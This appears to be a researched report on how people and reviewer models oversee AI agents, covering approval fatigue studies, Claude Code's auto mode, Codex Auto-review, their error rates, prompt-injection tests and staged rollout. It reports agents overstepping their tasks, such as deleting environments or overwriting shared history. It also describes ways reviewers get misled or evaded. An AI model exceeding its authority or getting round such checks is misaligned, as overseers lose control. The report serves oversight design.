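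An agent trying to fix a fault may decide within minutes to delete a whole environment, which an engineer with the same rights may never consider. Amazon is right that a person could misuse the same role, but access acceptable for an experienced employee can still be too broad for an agent acting in that employee's name. This is a good reason to give the agent its own credential. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default, but users configure which actions it can take.

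Mandatory peer review requires a second person to approve access. It works best if the system withholds access until that person agrees, because engineers under pressure may forget a rule that the system doesn't enforce. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer or whether its rule covers access by agents.

Further outages at Amazon again raised the question of how far an error's effects can spread in March 2026. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, Fortune (2026) reported. It blamed systems that had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have, rather than AI. Internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that reference was removed before a meeting about the incidents.

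### Whether a limit is real

To test a limit, a team can ask whether it would hold if the agent ignored its instructions. The written rules at PocketOS would not, but a $100 refund cap in the payment system would. An approval point would hold if the software blocks the action until someone answers, but not if the model controls when approval is requested.

The team should then try the forbidden action in a test system, using the agent's own credentials. For the shop, that means requesting a $101 refund and checking that the payment system rejects it. Codex includes a command that runs any other command inside its sandbox, so a team can check whether a blocked file or website is out of reach. The team should repeat the attempt by other routes, for example through the API as well as the dashboard, and with the server that supplies the central settings disconnected, because an agent could use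 any gap the team finds.

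## How well people review approval requests

Even when an agent can't bypass an approval step, how well that step protects a company depends on how well the approver judges the request. In a trial Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command in a permission request, and 86% approved it. In other experiments from 2026, people stopped between about a quarter and three-quarters of harmful actions or defects, depending partly on the information they had.

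### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

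Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The reviewer model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. It allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the automated check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands the model missed. They would have refused about 16 if they had spotted these as often as the rest, so the commands the model missed were probably harder for people to recognize too.

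Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At a 5% catch rate, the online shop's three-minute check would pay for itself only on refunds above $1,500. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly may have reached their fiftieth request sooner, which could explain part of the drop. Fatigue made the reviews worse, but it doesn't explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

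The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have assumed that damage in a test environment didn't matter. Developers protecting their own company's database might read more carefully. But people often take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the trial to justify making auto mode the default. It doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or the model refused, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 13.6% catch rate is good evidence that people can review routine requests very badly, but the rate may differ for other teams' reviewers.

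Data from real use suggest the same. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work being done.

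### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic takes Claude Code's 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. The rate alone can't show this, because most requests are probably safe. If 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A careless reviewer who refuses 4 of the harmful requests and 26 harmless ones also approves 97%. To tell the two reviewers apart, a team has to know which requests were harmful.

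The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But the gap between 3% and 39% is weak evidence that users pay more attention to plans, because a plan combines many decisions and one bad decision can be enough to reject it. If a user objected to 3% of individual decisions and a plan contained 16 unrelated ones, the user would reject 39% of plans. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

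Developers' own accounts suggest they concentrate on requests that look risky. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. A developer who reviews this way could approve nearly everything and still stop an obvious mistake.

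Human approval fails when a dangerous request looks routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 reports of harm to users' files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command is short and common, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to the harm in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. A few involved both. Because every report describes harm, the numbers don't show how often such requests cause no harm.

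### How developers oversee agents

Approval requests are only part of how developers control agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. They found four forms of oversight work:

- Control in advance: developers write instructions and set limits, such as a list of things the agent may never delete.
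- Planning with the agent: they agree on an approach and divide the task into small pieces that are easier to check.
- Monitoring during the work: they watch the agent's actions and interrupt it if necessary.
- Review afterwards: they read the code, run tests and ask for corrections.

The developers rarely monitored agents during the work, perhaps because the small tasks they delegated finished quickly. Some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long. One found that redirecting an agent halfway through didn't work, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

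Developers talked most about reviewing the work after the agent had done it. Agents can make this harder because they write a lot of code, and developers understand code less well when someone else wrote it. After each correction, some developers felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else.

To save time, many developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the result for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another approved every line individually because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

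Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, and all were experienced users of agents. The interviews are good evidence that developers use these shortcuts, but not of how common the shortcuts are or how many errors developers miss by using them.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people fix an agent's code when it passes its tests but is still wrong. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

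Most participants checked the code, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's charges but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants went beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence of the defect in only 35 and recognized what the evidence meant in 30 of those.

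This experiment is about finished code, but an employee who approves refunds could make the same mistake. The order shows that the customer bought a kettle, but the employee must also check the payment history to see that the shop has already refunded it. Telling reviewers which records to compare is therefore more useful than telling them to "check carefully".

### Why supervision gets harder as agents improve

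Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As a machine takes over more work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening at any moment, but needs that skill and knowledge when the machine fails. A more reliable machine can make this worse, because the operator has fewer reasons to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents.

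In the shop, an employee who has handled thousands of refund claims may recognize a suspicious one immediately, but may become slower to notice one after a year of approving the agent's decisions. A new employee who has only approved the agent's decisions may never learn to recognize suspicious claims.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people using AI to write and make decisions. The experiments on agents described here lasted only one session, so they can't show whether months of approving requests erode a reviewer's skill.

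Attention can fade much faster. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds, a single success may be enough to make people trust the agent again.

### Training reviewers or sending them fewer requests

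Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to help people stay capable of judging an agent's work. They propose changes to three things:

- Interfaces: before a consequential decision, reviewers could record their own view and only then see the agent's recommendation.
- Training: reviewers would learn which errors to expect and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Schedules: employers would provide breaks and rotate people between tasks, or between working with AI and without it.

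They also recommend that people not review work they would benefit from approving, and that employers drop targets that reward speed over careful reading. At the shop, for example, reviewers could handle some refund claims themselves each week and get no bonus for clearing the queue quickly.

These measures take working time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike interfaces that force them to think. They argue for their proposals but do not test them. Many of the measures come from research on other kinds of automation, and their effect on reviewers of AI agents is uncertain.

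Anthropic and OpenAI have reduced the number of approval requests people see by using sandboxes and a reviewer model that approves or denies routine requests. Anthropic argues that manual approval requires developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The two approaches can be combined. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for matters that don't require judgement. But if a model handles the easy requests, people review only the rare, difficult ones and get less practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Reviewers who see fewer requests may therefore need more training.

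There is little evidence that people judge requests better just because they receive fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, appointments and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

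People who had to review all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For another group, a model allowed eight necessary actions and sent people the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group spent less time on approvals, an average of 120 seconds instead of 142, but blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions, 53.9%. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a full working day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions went ahead when the reviewer saw every request and 42% when the reviewer saw about two-thirds, but Turan assumed the rate of fatigue.

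The remaining participants in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Later participants all joined this group instead of being assigned at random, but the result was similar without them.

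Some approvals in this experiment were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, for example, which many travelers would welcome. But participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, even though some groups were better than others at blocking actions they hadn't requested, so a team can't judge its reviewers by how confident they feel.

### Explaining the consequences

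Giving reviewers better information has stronger experimental support. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. Half of the requests were harmful. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor "report.csv". The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, but the agent has put the individual invoices in the file.

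Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
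| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version showed the user's original instruction and a statement that the agent had built the attachment from individual invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It linked the statement to the steps that supported it, but left the decision about whether the action was allowed to the reviewer.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether organizing that information helped further. After statistical adjustment, the last screen, which organized the information, reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Neither screen worked better than the other when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps.

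The better screens also took longer to read, and people refused more harmless requests when using them. Suppose a team receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. At the rates in the experiment, replacing the short description with the explanation of consequences would stop about three more harmful requests, but it would also add nearly five hours of reading and almost 60 refusals of harmless requests. In practice, people who know that most requests are harmless may refuse fewer of them, though they may also catch fewer harmful ones. Detailed explanations therefore make the most sense for a small number of serious actions.

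A preview of the consequences also has to be accurate. Hossain and colleagues based theirs on the software's record of the agent's actions, because the agent's description could be wrong. In a separate test, their monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If it misses a violation, the reviewer may get a reassuring but incomplete explanation. Hossain and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which an interface helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence.

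For a refund, the preview could read, "The shop has already refunded this $60 order. Approving will pay the customer another $60." That would help the reviewer more than a line saying only that the agent wants to issue a refund. The software should take both amounts from the payment system.

### Checking at the right moment

Checking an agent's work earlier can save work. If an agent makes a mistake in step 3 of a 12-step task and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo ten steps. If the user checks after step 4, it may have to redo only two. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the total time spent checking, finding errors and redoing work. In an experiment, these checkpoints reduced task time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The experiment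 measured time and preference in tasks where participants expected mistakes, so it doesn't show how many errors people would catch in ordinary work.

When a person reviews an agent's finished work, most of the log may be irrelevant. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 tasks in which agents used websites and found that only about a quarter of the steps contained evidence a person needed to verify the answer. The paper's tool shows the relevant pages with the agent's search filters still in place, so a user can notice, for example, that the agent searched for apartments in the wrong city. In a test with 14 people, the tool reduced the time and effort needed for tasks that participants completed correctly. However, it found 86% of the relevant pages, so a reviewer could miss a mistake on a page it left out.

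### Planting test cases

A team can measure how often its reviewers catch harmful requests by planting some among the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and suggest that reviewers who miss planted requests could take a break, change tasks or get more training. The software must prevent a planted action from running if a reviewer approves it.

Dissanayake and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence that such tests also improve reviews. After three tasks, they showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 27.8% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51.4% afterwards. More of their checks revealed the defect, and they interpreted the results better, but they didn't check more often and their confidence hardly changed. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because every participant received feedback.

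The shop could add one false refund request a day to its 160 real ones. If reviewers caught 7 of the first 50, their true catch rate would probably be between 7% and 26%. If they caught 40, it would probably be between 67% and 89%. Ten working weeks would be enough to distinguish a nearly useless check from a good one. The shop's own result would be a better guide for it than Anthropic's 13.6%, because none of the experiments described here followed employees who approve refunds, payments or medical decisions as part of their job.

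But one planted request a day probably won't keep reviewers alert if attention fades after a single success. The planted requests should also resemble real errors, such as a second refund for the same order, because reviewers will soon learn to recognize absurd ones. If the shop penalizes reviewers for missing planted requests, they may start refusing anything unusual, so the shop should also count how many valid refunds they refuse.

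## Letting a second model decide routine requests

People miss many harmful requests once approving them becomes routine, so Anthropic and OpenAI let a reviewer model answer most of the requests their coding agents would otherwise send to a person. Anthropic's auto mode in Claude Code checks most commands before they run, while OpenAI's Auto-review in Codex checks only requests to leave the sandbox. In the companies' own tests, both stopped most harmful actions and refused few harmless ones. These results come from coding, so a team whose agent handles refunds or patient records would have to measure its own error rates.

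### How auto mode checks an action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test and clean up old branches. As Anthropic's engineers describe the process, each action goes through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. The agent can read and search files without a check, and it can run any command that a narrow allow rule permits.
2. The agent can also edit files inside the project, where mistakes are easy to undo.
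3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewer model. The model answers with a single yes or no, and its instructions are to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the software asks the same model again, this time with instructions to reason first. The action fails only if the model still decides to block it.

Most actions pass the quick check, so the model rarely needs the slower, more expensive reasoning. In this example, the agent could repair the test at the second step. A command to delete branches on the remote server would fail at the fourth step, because the request was vague and the deletion would be hard to reverse.

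When the second model refuses a request, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent might, for example, ask the developer which branches to remove. At launch, the refusal included the second model's reason. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in most sessions received only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", which makes an alternative harder to find.

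After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. When a script ran Claude Code unattended, with nobody to ask, the March version ended the run at that point. In the September version, the agent keeps working and only the refused action stays blocked. A company that relied on the earlier behavior would now need its own rule for stopping the run.

The reviewer's instructions treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user agrees to it. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission to make a change. The default policy also has more than 20 rules against actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or switching off logs.

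A developer can add a limit during the conversation. If they tell the agent not to upload any code yet, for example, the reviewer will block uploads. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the limit can disappear along with the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

Auto mode also checks work that one agent passes to another. Without this check, instructions that the first agent invented for the second would look like a user's request. A separate scan looks for prompt injection in the files and web pages the agent reads and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

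### How Auto-review checks a request

Codex can work freely inside its sandbox, but it has to ask before it connects to a blocked website or edits a file outside the permitted folders. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that has a second Codex agent answer these requests instead of the user. If the reviewer approves, that action runs, but the sandbox's restrictions don't change. If it refuses, the first agent receives the reason and has to find a safer way or ask the user.

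Codex ends its current turn after the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can still refuse it if company policy doesn't let users make that exception.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from OpenAI's own use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer model, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three.

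This is largely due to the sandbox, which let 93% of the actions run without review. A team with a badly fitted sandbox would send the reviewer far more requests. OpenAI advises such a team to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a folder the agent regularly needs, rather than teach the reviewer to approve the same requests repeatedly.

The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox also went unreviewed. If Codex had deleted the wrong file in a folder it was allowed to change, Auto-review would not have checked the deletion.

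### What the reviewer can see

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results from the record before the reviewer model reads it, so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the reviewer. When Anthropic's engineers left this material in, the reviewer was worse at recognizing when the agent had exceeded its task. When they removed the user's messages along with this material, the reviewer missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

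The reviewing model may lack a fact it needs. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up. Anthropic fills some of these gaps with facts from the software. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for any and shows the reviewer the result.

OpenAI's reviewer is given more to read, usually including the agent's progress updates and the results of its tool calls, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, with read-only access. This gives it more evidence, but also more text that could mislead it.

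The choice would matter for the online shop because a reviewer without the payment history couldn't tell a second refund for a cracked kettle from the first. If the shop copied Anthropic's design, its software would have to get that history from the payment system and pass it to the reviewer.

The shop would also have to change what the reviewer counts as consent. A developer who asks Claude Code to delete a file usually has the right to delete it, but a customer who asks for a refund is asking for the shop's money. The reviewer should therefore judge the refund against the shop's policy and treat the customer's message only as a claim to check.

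### Error rates at launch

Both companies published test results within days of releasing their systems.

| | Auto mode, March 2026 | Auto-review, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions refused | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Leaks or attacks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 9.8% of synthetic prompt injections |

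The table doesn't show that Auto-review is better at catching overreach (actions beyond what the user wanted), because OpenAI tested it on invented cases, which may be clearer than real ones. Auto mode did much better on invented data leaks than on real overreach, although those are different kinds of harm.

The 17% miss rate is based on nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer may miss more of those.

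In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent tried to overwrite the shared version history, which the user had not mentioned. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good. Developers can reduce the problem by naming exactly what they want changed or deleted.

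Trębacz and colleagues also report that, in a harder test, Auto-review would have refused at least one action in 96.1% of runs. This measure is more lenient, because the agent may already have done damage before the reviewer refuses an action.

Their reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. More powerful models were better at spotting risks and understanding what the user wanted, so a team can improve accuracy somewhat by paying for a stronger reviewer.

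### Why most refusals are false alarms

Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful. At its launch error rates, auto mode would stop about 8 of them, along with about 40 (0.4%) of the 9,990 harmless actions. Only about one refusal in six would be correct, and that share depends heavily on how common harmful actions are.

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Share of refusals that are correct |
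|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

The same arithmetic explains why auto mode's reviewer runs a quick check and then a slower one. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of real overreach but stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. With 10 harmful actions in 10,000, it would stop about 9 of them along with 849 harmless ones. The slower check would remove about 800 of those false alarms and let roughly one more harmful action through.

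In auto mode, a false alarm usually means one more attempt, because the agent receives the refusal and tries something else. Forty false alarms would be a serious nuisance if each one stopped the work until a person answered. A reviewer that ended the task after any refusal would need a much lower false alarm rate.

A count of refusals is poor evidence that a reviewer is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, contained a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But a reviewer that wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless actions would produce at least one refusal in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions. Gusto would have to read a sample of the refusals to estimate how many were justified.

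A reviewer model could cut the shop's daily review time from eight hours to about 12 minutes. Suppose the model answers the 160 daily requests that now go to an employee, and the employee sees only those it refuses. If 2% of the requests are wrong, and the model catches 83% of those and refuses 1% of the others, the employee reads about four requests a day. A wrong action goes ahead about once every two days, slightly less often than when employees review every request and catch 80% of the wrong ones.

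The error rates in this calculation come from coding, and refunds may be easier or harder to judge. The shop could find out by running the model alongside its employees for a few weeks, with planted requests among the real ones, before letting the model's approvals take effect.

### Later tests by outside companies

Anthropic hired two companies to test auto mode before making it the default. One of them, Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

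Part of this retest used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of those that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. The gain therefore wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had worked on. But Anthropic did not publish a new false alarm rate with these results, so the reviewer may also flag more harmless actions than before.

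Trajectory Labs tested resistance to prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

These results are better evidence about the Claude models than about auto mode. Even with all approval checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks on Claude succeeded, so there was almost nothing left for the reviewer to catch. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. But Codex's full-access mode also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for all of the difference.

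Repeating one scenario ten times also provides less evidence than testing ten different scenarios. If each scenario counts as one test, zero successes in 72 is still compatible with a success rate of about 4% in new scenarios. The tests used software from July 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### What happened in real use

Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data.

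Harm counted as serious if the grading model scored it 7 or higher out of 10, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so auto mode may not have caused the difference. Auto mode was still a preview at the time, and people working on live systems may have preferred to approve each action themselves, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. If so, manual sessions could contain more serious harm because the work was more dangerous.

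Comparing only flagged sessions can also show a difference in harm rates between the modes when there is none. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each were seriously harmful and flagged. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of them would be harmful. If it flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode users give their agents more unusual tasks, only 2.4% would be. Anthropic would need the rate of harm among all sessions to rule this out.

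The productivity figure has a similar weakness. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests. Fewer interruptions may well have helped, but developers who already produced a lot of code had the most to gain from auto mode and may have been the first to turn it on. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the value of the work, since a developer can split the same work into more pull requests.

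Anthropic could get closer to an answer by using the dates when the default changed. Individual and Team accounts moved to auto mode weeks before Enterprise accounts did. If harm fell or output rose in those weeks on Individual and Team accounts but not on Enterprise accounts, the users' own choices would be a less likely explanation. A company could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning its developers to the two modes.

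### From option to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview for Team customers on March 24, 2026, and made it generally available on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became the default on individual and Team plans on August 14, Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on those plans for the extra computation. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though some received a one-time offer to switch.

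In the September documentation, Claude Code sessions on enterprise accounts still started with manual approval. Version 2.1.283, released late that month, made auto mode the starting mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*). In a later version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the default likewise depends on the software version and no longer on the customer's plan.

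Anthropic announced the new default for most of its other apps on October 22, again starting with individual and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organizations. Employees at an Enterprise company could therefore start in auto mode in the terminal but with manual approval in another app. Administrators can set the starting mode for everyone in Claude Code, or turn auto mode off.

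The same approach is spreading to agents outside coding. In November, Anthropic's release notes described a new default for Managed Agents, a service that other companies use to build and run agents. The setup tool now gives a new agent's built-in tools a policy labeled "Judge risky actions", and a developer has to opt out to let them run without asking. This default adds oversight for developers who would otherwise have chosen no check, whereas auto mode in Claude Code often replaces a human reviewer.

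OpenAI has kept Auto-review optional for longer. In May 2026, Codex sent approval requests to the user by default, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026). In August, OpenAI added a command-line option that sends them to the reviewer instead for one session (*Codex CLI v0.147.0*, 2026), so users still had to turn Auto-review on.

Later that month OpenAI also retired a stricter setting, under which Codex asked a person about every command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) describes this setting as a second layer of protection for unfamiliar projects. Teams that used it now have to rely more on the sandbox.

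Both companies use their own reviewers widely. By April, Auto-review sessions accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI. Adobe, a customer, runs auto mode for an agent that builds and checks pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Its engineers still review the finished pages and decide whether they go live, so they can catch a wrong price before buyers see it.

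### Objections and the companies' replies

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers sometimes managed to mislead Auto-review into approving a command, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems ever to offer certainty. Anthropic's engineers call auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every request carefully.

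Both companies reply that model review should be compared with what users actually do. Many Claude Code users had written very broad allow rules or turned the checks off, and OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff let Codex run any Python command outside the sandbox. For those users, a model reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions still stops most of the harmful actions that would otherwise have gone through. A team whose human reviewers catch nearly everything would lose protection by switching, so a team should know its own catch rate before it decides.

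Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but objects that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial with paid testers. He also wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, since Anthropic commissioned them. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. Anthropic partly agrees, and its documentation recommends a sandbox or container as an additional layer. Limiting access is the better protection where the agent can do its job without the dangerous tool. It doesn't help the shop decide which refunds to pay, because the shop's agent needs the refund tool.

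*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test of auto mode, found more misses on tasks that were deliberately ambiguous.

The agent and its reviewer may also share blind spots, because auto mode's reviewer is itself a Claude model. It is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but in some sessions it is the same model as the agent. If the agent mistakes a live database for a test copy because of a misleading name, the reviewer may make the same mistake. The 17% miss rate already reflects some of this overlap, since all 52 cases were actions a Claude agent had really attempted. Tests on invented cases are less likely to reflect it.

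OpenAI argues that the two agents have different jobs. The working agent has to finish the task and may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge one request. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, which serves a similar purpose. Separate roles should help when the agent is too intent on finishing, but they help less when both models lack the same information. A team could test this by having another company's model judge a sample of approved actions and reading the ones it would reject.

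Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model's requests could look harmless. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

Delegating approvals also makes mistakes harder to find afterwards. False alarms are easy to notice in Claude Code because it lists the actions its reviewer refused, and the user can retry one with manual approval. But a harmful action that the reviewer approved looks like any other completed step. Codex saves its reviewer's sessions on the user's computer, so a team can read a sample of the approvals.

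If a company writes a rule that a certain command always needs a person's approval, Claude Code still stops and asks for it in auto mode. For example, a team could let the reviewer model handle downloads and test runs but require a person's approval for every release to its live systems.

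## Widening autonomy in stages

A team that doesn't yet know how often its agent is wrong can grant autonomy in steps, which engineers call a staged rollout. The agent starts with no power to act, and the team gives it more only when the evidence supports the change. Clinical trials test new drugs in a similar way, and Bengio and colleagues recommend a gradual rollout modeled on them for studying AI's effects on users' mental health.

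### What each stage can teach

For the online shop, the usual sequence would look like this.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the shop learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Decides past or live refund claims without paying anything | How often its decisions differ from the employees' | How customers would respond to it |
| Suggestion | Proposes a decision, and an employee issues the refund | Which suggestions employees change, and why | Whether the agent uses the refund tool correctly |
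| Action after approval | Prepares the refund, which waits for an employee | Whether the amount and the card are right | How many errors the employees miss |
| Action with a sample reviewed | Pays refunds alone, and employees read some of them later | How often it errs when nobody checks first | How often rare errors occur |
| Action within limits | Pays refunds alone up to a fixed amount | Losses and complaints over months | Errors that nobody reports |

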